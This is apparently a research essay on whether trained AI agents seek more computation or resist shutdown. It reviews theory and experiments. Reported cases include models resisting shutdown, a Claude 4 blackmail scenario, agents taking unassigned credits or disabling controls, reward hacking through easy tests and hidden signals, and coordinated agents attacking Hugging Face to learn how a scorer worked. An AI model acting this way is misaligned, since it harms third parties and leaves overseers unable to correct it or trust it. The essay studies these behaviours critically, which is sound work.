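*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) suggests that a model is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes along with reward. If so, the developers could separate some of these goals by varying the limit. If some questions allow 500 tokens and others 8,000, a model that always aims for 2,000 will lose reward on both. A model that values finishing within whatever limit the user states will do well on all of them. But that goal restrains the model only when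 a user sets a limit.

The model may also have no final goal of this kind. Ngo and colleagues regard it as an open question how far existing networks plan towards goals that they represent internally. A model could stop near 2,000 tokens out of something like habit, and keep doing so after the limit is gone. Its demand for computation would then be small, but no goal would guarantee that it stayed small in unfamiliar situations.

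### Why training might produce limited goals

People usually ask language models for bounded things, such as a translation or a repaired program. If a model comes to value doing what people ask, its goal is limited by the bounds of each request. Some evidence suggests that models learn to follow instructions generally. Ngo and colleagues point out that InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French.

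A general understanding of instructions could also prevent the literal readings that lead to over-verification, such as treating a request for 32 paperclips as a reason to cover a planet in machines that count them. Thorstad uses this kind of argument against the worry that goals learned in training will go badly wrong elsewhere. In one well-known experiment, a simple agent learned to open chests with keys and then, when keys were plentiful, collected far more than it could use. When Thorstad suggested this strategy to GPT-4o, the model replied that hoarding keys was pointless because the game rewarded opened chests. He argues that broad training narrows the range of such mistakes, much as experience does in people.

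GPT-4o's answer shows that it understood the game, but is weaker evidence of what goals it would have after training on a similar reward. Ngo and colleagues stress that the training algorithm, not the model, selects the model's goals. It favors goals that lead to high reward and have properties such as simplicity, and a model can understand what its developers want without sharing that goal. But a model must understand a request to follow its spirit, so Thorstad is probably right that the simplest agents are a poor guide here.

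Developers can also train systems directly not to seek excessive power. Carlsmith considers this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in reply to people who attribute human power-seeking to evolution. Evolution often selected for power-seeking, whereas developers can try to prevent it. Carlsmith suggests that training systems to avoid it across a wide enough range of situations might not be very hard, but still expects systems that plan strategically towards flawed objectives to have some incentive to seek power by default.

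### Why training might produce open-ended goals

Some requests are unbounded. If developers reward a model for the profit it makes, a time limit restricts how much it can earn in one episode, but every extra dollar still brings more reward. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent like this discovering that it can make money by sending ransomware. Longer tasks also encourage unbounded goals. Ngo and colleagues expect that training on scientific research or on running large organizations could directly produce what they call broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales or in unprecedented situations.

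Training on short tasks might also produce goals with no time limit, because "follow instructions" is a simpler goal than "follow instructions up to a particular time step", and training tends to favor simple solutions. Ngo and colleagues also mention networks that learn a procedure on short problems and then apply it to problems longer than any in their training. They compare this with the human desire for approval, which evolved in small groups of neighbors but now leads people to seek the approval of strangers across the world and of later generations.

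The argument from simplicity is weaker when the task supplies the limit. "Answer this question" is bounded without the extra clause that "answer questions until Friday" needs. Training would therefore probably remove an arbitrary deadline from a goal more easily than the natural end of a task. An agent with the goal "answer this question" might still check its answer more than necessary.

A model could also come to value resources for their own sake. Many tasks require an agent to acquire resources before it can succeed, so acquiring them is correlated with reward across many kinds of training. Ngo and colleagues compare this to how people evolved to want social approval because it helped their ancestors reproduce. If the same happened with computing power, a model might want more of it even for a task it could finish with what it already had.

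Ngo and colleagues describe how a goal that extends past the end of the episode could survive training. A model that used its 2,000 tokens to prepare for next year would give worse answers, and the training algorithm would change it. But a model that cares about the distant future and understands that it is in training may do exactly what its developers want, so that they deploy it with a goal they didn't intend still intact. If it cared only about the present episode, it would pursue that goal at once and score badly, and the algorithm would change it.

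Suppose, for example, that 99 per cent of the unintended goals a model might acquire concern only the current episode and 1 per cent extend beyond it. If training removes 999 in 1,000 of the short-term goals and none of the long-term ones, the remaining long-term goals outnumber the short-term ones by about ten to one. This comparison leaves out models with the goal the developers intended, which may be far more common than models with either kind of unintended goal. It also assumes that a model acquires its long-term goal, and understands its own training well enough to protect that goal, before training has settled on a different one.

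Some researchers worry that developers will accidentally teach models with short tasks to care about what happens long after those tasks end. Suppose a model fakes its test results, and developers discover this weeks later and train it on such cases. The model may learn not to fake results, or it may learn only not to fake them in ways that people will notice within weeks. In the second case, it has learned to care about what happens weeks after its task.

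### When trained agents avoid shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar ask how far the earlier theorems about random goals apply to goals that fit an agent's training. They consider an agent in a situation unlike any it met in training, where it can either shut down permanently or take other actions that lead to states it can revisit repeatedly. None of these states occurred in training, so the rewards a goal assigns to them don't affect whether the goal fits the training.

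Suppose shutting down is best under one of these goals. The reward for shutdown must then be higher than the reward for any state the agent could keep revisiting, provided the agent doesn't discount too steeply. If we swap the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those states, the goal still fits the training, but the agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on. With n such states, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favor staying on, or 90 per cent when n = 9.

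The discount factor γ affects how many states count. For a state that the agent reaches on its mth move and can then stay in, the swap works when

γ^(m−1)/(1 − γ) > 1

At γ = 0.5, a state counts only if the agent can reach it in a single move. The limit rises to 22 moves at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. So the result is much weaker for an agent that learned to discount future reward heavily, unless it can reach many such states immediately.

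The proof also requires that no reward is negative, which excludes the step penalties described above. If an agent came to value reward exactly as the gridworld defines it, nearly every step would be worth −0.01 to it. Swapping rewards would no longer guarantee that it prefers to stay on, because staying on could mean receiving the penalty repeatedly. A penalty meant to make an agent work quickly might then make it prefer to stop altogether, as negative rewards did for AIXI.

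Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent is not equally likely to learn every goal that fits its training. If you find a stranger's albino snake unattended, you will leave it alone even if you have never seen one, because you have learned about snakes and theft in general. If every goal that fit the training were equally likely, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be as likely to have a goal that favors stealing albino snakes as one that doesn't. Thorstad argues that present-day models generalize much better than this, and that an agent with experience of shutdown requests could apply that experience to new ones.

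This is a convincing objection to using 90 per cent as a forecast. Krakovna and Kramar themselves call the assumption a simplification and want future work to relax it. Their argument still shows that good behavior in training can't rule out a goal that favors staying on, so any prediction has to rely on how models generalize. The proof also shows little about an agent that declines more computing power, because such an agent can carry on with what it has, whereas an agent that shuts down in their model can do nothing further.

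### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method that deliberately limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later in the episode. MONA trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

immediate reward + approval

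where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose an agent can rent a server, which lowers its immediate reward by 0.1 but raises its reward at the next step from 0.5 to 0.9. Ordinary training teaches it to rent, since its total reward over the two steps is 0.8 with the server and 0.5 without it. MONA without approval teaches it not to rent, because only the immediate loss of 0.1 counts. If the overseer gives an approval of 0.3 for renting, the agent learns to rent. MONA therefore doesn't change how useful the computation is, but it lets the overseer decide whether the agent learns to seek it.

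As with any agent that looks only one step ahead, much depends on the length of the step. Farquhar and colleagues count everything up to the next reward or the next response from the environment as one step, and they advise designers to keep steps too short for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous within one.

The gridworld with the step penalty was one of their three tests. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box fall in. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. The second box is worth 1, so the penalty deters the agent only if the extra work takes 100 steps or more. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera, while one trained with MONA pushed in a single box. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the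 task well, but they could still find a planning horizon that let it do so without cheating.

The other two experiments used an older Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy, which gave it a high reward for bad code. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs according to separate tests. In the other experiment, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its choice of words, but MONA didn't.

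These results depend on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on trial runs by a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals returned. An overseer who wants the benefits of MONA therefore can't simply reward what works. This limits what the agent can achieve, because it won't learn an excellent plan that the overseer fails to appreciate. Their example is a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because people can still mostly detect and correct those systems' failures.

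*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats the gridworld test with five ways of producing approval. When the approval came from a learned model, the agents didn't optimize well enough, but they were trained less than in the original experiment. With more training they might recover their abilities or start to cheat again, and the experiments so far don't show which.

MONA also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted final goal. It removes one incentive to plan ahead, but a model may already have learned to do so from human writing or earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a strong character of its own could still pursue a long-term plan that MONA never rewarded.

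### No preference about how long to run

Thornley suggests giving agents a preferential gap between running for a short time and a long time. Such an agent prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long. It would have no reason to resist shutdown just to gain more time, though it could still care about doing its task well in whatever time it has.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in gridworlds to behave like this, in work that Thorstad examines. The agents collect coins and can extend an episode by stepping on a button. The reward pays an agent less for repeatedly choosing the same length, so it learns to vary. Cullen and colleagues measure how evenly it does so by

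neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the episode has length l. An agent that chooses between two lengths with equal probability scores 1. One that picks the longer episode nine times in ten scores 0.47, and one that always picks it scores 0. A second measure, usefulness, compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in an episode of the same length. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

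Thorstad objects that the second measure leaves out a large loss. Suppose a short episode allows one coin and a long one allows ten. An agent that always extends the episode collects ten coins, while a perfectly neutral agent collects 5.5 on average, yet both have a usefulness of 1. Thorstad points out that the number of coins lost can grow without limit if longer episodes allow more coins. As a share of what the first agent collects, the loss stays below one half with two equally likely lengths, but it can approach nine tenths with ten. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

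This training reduces an agent's desire for computation less than it reduces its resistance to shutdown. An agent with no preference between short and long episodes still wants a faster processor if it would help the agent collect more coins in both. It loses only the reason to use the processor to keep itself running.

Slow investments are different if the agent can't tell in advance how long an episode will last. Suppose short and long episodes are equally likely, and fetching the processor takes the whole of a short one. An agent that fetches it has a usefulness of 0 in short episodes and at most 1 in long ones, so its average is at most 0.5. An agent that ignores it has a usefulness of 1 in short episodes and more than 0 in long ones, so its average is above 0.5. An agent that maximized average usefulness would therefore ignore the processor, even if fetching it would bring a million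 more coins in a long episode.

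## What trained systems do when more computation is available

A model that learns to keep to a limit in training may not do so afterwards, so researchers also test trained models. Most of these tests measure related behavior rather than how a model responds to an offer of much more computation. For example, researchers may check whether it holds a quantity at a target level, lets people switch it off, or takes resources that belong to someone else. A result usually has several possible explanations. The model may have misread its instructions, treated the test as fiction, learned that persistence brings reward, or acquired a final goal that more resources would serve.

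### Holding a quantity at a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models could keep a quantity near a set value, much as a body regulates its temperature. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, while random changes pushed the quantity up or down. It then received a reward that was highest at the target and fell on either side of it. Each test consisted of ten trials of 100 steps.

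With one target, both models largely succeeded. With two independent targets, they often began well and then consumed far too much of one quantity. One model began increasing its consumption at every step. Sometimes a model also stopped correcting the other quantity. Trials that went wrong usually didn't recover, although the models were far below their context limits.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimization. But overshooting the target lowered the model's reward, so it did not help achieve the stated goal. An over-verifying agent would instead reach the target and then keep checking that it had done so.

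Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest several explanations in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same tests. One is that a model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent actions and loses track of its instructions. A model that has consumed two units, then three, then four might consume five next only because that continues the pattern. Another is that a confused model falls back on maximization because its training rewarded more of whatever it was doing. They leave open whether the models fail because their ability is limited or because training produced a tendency to fail this way.

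The first explanation fits the late start of the failures, since a model has more of its own history to copy by then. It doesn't explain why the copying so often led to too much consumption rather than too little. But the models weren't greedy in every test. When they had to harvest a renewable resource, one took so much that it slowed the regrowth, while the other let the resource reach its maximum and then took less than it could have. In a test with two goods that had diminishing returns, both models frequently pursued one and ignored the other. An explicit hint to balance the goods helped a great deal, which would be surprising if the models had a firm goal of maximizing one thing.

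### Longer reasoning that makes answers worse

A model that fails at a bounded task may simply be bad at the task, and the same may be true of a model whose answers get worse with more computation. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) studies how accuracy changes as models write out longer reasoning before they answer. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. The researchers then built tasks to look for cases where longer reasoning hurts, and found some. They counted a decline only if accuracy changed by more than 2 per cent and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Because they went looking for such tasks, their results are little evidence of how common the problem is.

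Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time after short reasoning and 70 per cent of the time after long reasoning. If its goal is a correct answer, the extra reasoning is counterproductive. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to an ideal agent, which could ignore the extra reasoning and give the answer it would have given without it. A language model can't easily do that, because everything it has written becomes part of the input for its answer.

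The goal itself still leaves plenty of use for computation. The same model could reason briefly three times and give the most common answer. If its errors were independent and each question had only two possible answers, it would be right 89.6 per cent of the time. (Real errors are rarely independent, so the gain would be smaller.)

*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) shows that training can change how longer reasoning affects a model that answers questions about sound recordings. Before training, the model did much worse when it reasoned for longer. After standard reinforcement learning, its results were erratic and showed no clear benefit from length. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of its reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. With an added penalty for overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1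 per cent after only about 35 to 40 tokens.

The task was always to answer correctly, but the model's skill at using computation changed. The early losses therefore give no reason to call "answer correctly" an exception to the convergence claim. Identifying an exception requires holding the goal fixed while varying both the agent's competence and its circumstances. If computation becomes useful once the agent handles it better, the earlier losses came from the agent's lack of skill rather than its goal. It is also easy to misread a model that stops early, since it may have a modest goal or may not know what to do with more time.

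### Stopping when people ask

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether models would give up the time they needed to finish a task. They gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told each one partway through that requesting the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

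Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, and 2 per cent of the time when told that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* tests Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setting, with 1,000 runs for each version of the setting. It uses a stricter measure, which counts anything except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply.

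| Situation | How often Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7 per cent |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84 per cent |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100 per cent |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100 per cent |
| Shutdown request only after it has submitted its answers | 100 per cent |

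Many of the failures were mild, such as Gemini trying to submit its answers early or save its work. When it failed to comply despite the first instruction, it always mentioned completing its task or not losing its progress in its written reasoning. Given the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 attempts.

In a one-week project published by the training organization BlueDot, a participant repeated Palisade's experiment with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs under one of Palisade's original prompts, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's results. It resisted in none of 100 runs with the clarified instructions, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Zero in 1,000 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

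These results make it unlikely that the models had a strong desire to survive, but they did have an instrumental reason to stay on, because shutdown would have stopped them from finishing. A reader of Google DeepMind's post argues that this is the reasoning that worries people, and that clear instructions only outweighed it. Another participant replies that staying on to finish one task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation. Both points seem right. The models' reason to stay on lasted as long as the task did, as expected of agents with a bounded goal.

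Some of the resistance may also have come from Gemini treating the test as a puzzle. In a third of the episodes in which it failed to comply in the original setting, its reasoning raised the possibility that dealing with the shutdown message was the real challenge. With an instruction to comply, there were fewer failures, but the share rose to 89 per cent.

The last row of the table may be weak evidence against over-verification. The models let themselves be switched off, but only after they had finished and submitted their answers. If they could no longer correct a mistake, even an agent with serious doubts about its answers would have had nothing to gain from more time. A better test would let a model revise its answers until it shut down and measure how long it kept checking.

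*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes avoiding the problem of conflicting instructions by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For instance, a model might favor replacing a worse system with a better one, except when it is the worse system.

### Taking time and hardware that nobody assigned

Dramatic fictional scenarios make such tests harder to interpret. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 was given invented emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A model trained on many thrillers may have learned how such a story usually continues.

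*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests agents on ordinary office work. Three of its seven tasks closely match the convergence claim. In one, an agent has to submit a training job for graphics processors before a deadline, and could use an account with higher limits that it wasn't assigned. In another, it has to finish an analysis before its machine is removed, and could interfere with the removal. In the third, it has to save a training run that cost controls are about to end, and could disable the controls. Each task also has an official route, such as requesting an extension.

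Ten models each tried eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 attempts. They took the shortcut in 86 of these, or 5.1 per cent.

| Version of the tasks | Shortcuts in 210 attempts |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical and the framing existential | 3 |
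| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Comparing the two permitted versions gives the best evidence about the models' goals. Models took the shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it was useless. If they had come to value extra time, money or hardware for its own sake, they should have taken the shortcut in both versions. This suggests that they valued these resources mainly as a means to the task.

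When the official route was open, the models completed 98.9 per cent of the tasks and took a shortcut in 49 of 1,470 attempts. The number of shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 out of 210 when that route was blocked. Even then, most attempts ended without success. In one task, a cloud service was 500 credits short of its budget. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

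Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of these cases. The agent usually tried the official route, got stuck and kept going. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed 83 of the 86 as shortcuts directed at the task. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the relevant policy or limit before acting. However, opening a document isn't the same as understanding it, and 18 of the 86 shortcuts were permitted.

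A follow-up with two Gemini models suggests that this persistence can be weak. On blocked versions of the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle. The reporting option gives the agent another acceptable way to finish, which is what one would offer an agent whose main goal is to finish. The exact figures are unreliable because each version had only 18 attempts.

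The behavior was also concentrated in a few models and tasks. The same two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none in 168 attempts each. All ten models faced the same incentives, so the differences between them probably come from training. Three tasks, including the one with the condemned machine, produced 73 of the cases. The other four, including the one with the graphics processors, produced 13 in 960 attempts. Agents were therefore observed seeking time on a machine they already had much more often than seeking better hardware.

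These were short tasks in simulated workplaces. The models may have behaved well because they suspected a test, but only 11 transcripts clearly showed them considering that they might be in one, and they took no shortcut in ten of those. Suspicions they didn't write down would have gone unnoticed.

### How instrumental reasoning changes during training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding, so it might strengthen a habit of working around obstacles. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions from its training. The test used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks from 2025, in which a second model judges whether each response shows reasoning toward worrying actions, such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication or hiding unwanted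 behavior.

| Stage of training | Share of responses judged to show such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0 per cent |
| After learning from preferred answers | 38.2 per cent |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1 per cent |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4 per cent |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1 per cent |
| Final model | 11.8 per cent |

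A larger model from the same family fell from 35.5 per cent before reinforcement learning to 22.4 per cent at the end. Its intermediate versions were not tested. The reinforcement learning used problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a model has little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone to answer such problems correctly.

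The final decline is probably real for this benchmark, but it is less clear what the decline measures. Two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed on 88 per cent of the final model's responses but on only 55 per cent at step 200, little better than a coin toss. The peak is therefore much less certain than the final drop. The models could also write at most 1,024 tokens per response, so if later versions reason longer, some responses might have ended before the model described what it would do.

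The prompts can suggest bad behavior. In one, the model is in charge of a climate conference that skeptics may disrupt, and has to give its plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that proposes hidden steps may just be answering the question. Alparslan and colleagues labelled prompts for harmful framing and found that this framing didn't account for the decline, although their methods could detect only simple, linear effects. They also note that a model might become less likely to express such reasoning without losing it.

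### How much models say they value the future

A very impatient agent has little use for slow investments in hardware, so it would help to know how trained models weigh the future. *Utility Engineering* (2025) derives discount curves from models' choices between rewards at different times. GPT-4o's curve was close to a hyperbola, in which the weight of a reward after a delay d is

1/(1 + kd)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. The hyperbola fit larger models better than smaller ones, while exponential discounting fit them worse. The researchers take this to imply that the models place considerable weight on the future.

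That doesn't follow from the shape alone, because a hyperbola can start very steeply. *LLM economicus* (2024) fits the same formula to older models, using sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. Every model it tested discounted future money more steeply than people do.

The shape of the discount function still matters greatly for large projects. Suppose an agent values a reward one month away half as much as an immediate one, and must stop all other work for two years to build a data center. With exponential discounting, the data center must multiply the agent's output about 17 million times to be worth the wait. With hyperbolic discounting (k = 1 per month) and 50 years in which to produce output, doubling the output is enough.

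The hyperbolic agent might never start building the data center, though. If the data center would multiply the agent's output by less than about 18, the agent prefers to start next month, and next month it will prefer to wait again. An agent that foresaw these delays could commit itself in advance or start at once.

These curves do not establish the models' final goals. They come from answers to hypothetical questions, and a model trained on human writing might reproduce people's tendency to discount hyperbolically without planning anything. *Utility Engineering* finds that models moderately favored outcomes giving an AI non-coercive power, while larger models generally opposed coercive power. These stated preferences do not establish whether the models would work for the outcomes they favor.

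### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

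Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas an early account in The Decoder said they wanted to steal solutions to the test. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score without solving them. They apparently wanted the information on Hugging Face's computers more than the processing power.

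A passing score is a bounded goal, but the agents put in effort far out of proportion to it. Like an over-verifier, they doubted whether their work would count as a success. Some already had an answer to submit but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, and this belief contributed to the attack.

However, the incident has only a limited resemblance to Bostrom's example. His agent has almost certainly succeeded and has very little left to gain, while an agent that expects to fail an impossible task still has almost everything to gain. The incident is more like the case of the AI working on the Riemann hypothesis, whose goal has a definite end but may take any amount of effort to reach. It also resembles the blocked tasks in *Instrumental Choices*, in which agents took many more shortcuts when the official route could not succeed.

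Unclear instructions can't explain much of the attack because, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realized that it was outside the scope of their task and unethical. Training for persistence is a more plausible cause. The investigators describe one of the models involved, an internal model, as "highly-persistent", but they didn't establish how it became so.

A desire for self-preservation fits the evidence badly, because some agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. This is also not easily explained by each agent caring only about its own score. Some may have thought they had already lost any chance of passing. Other agents sought out those with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer, in one case pointing out that the agent had no score to lose. That explains why they had little to lose by volunteering, but not why they wanted to help. Wijk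 and colleagues report a general inclination to help "peers", which could be a learned goal that extends beyond the agent's own episode or an imitation of human teamwork.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, but that does not mean they declined. Of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. The overall participation rate depended heavily on which agents found the others.

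The investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had access to more than a thousand transcripts. Their account of the agents' motives depends partly on what the agents wrote while reasoning, which may not be complete or accurate. One could test this account by giving similar agents impossible tasks in a closed simulation and telling some of them exactly how the scorer works. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the agents that were told should stop trying to learn how it works, though they might still cheat.
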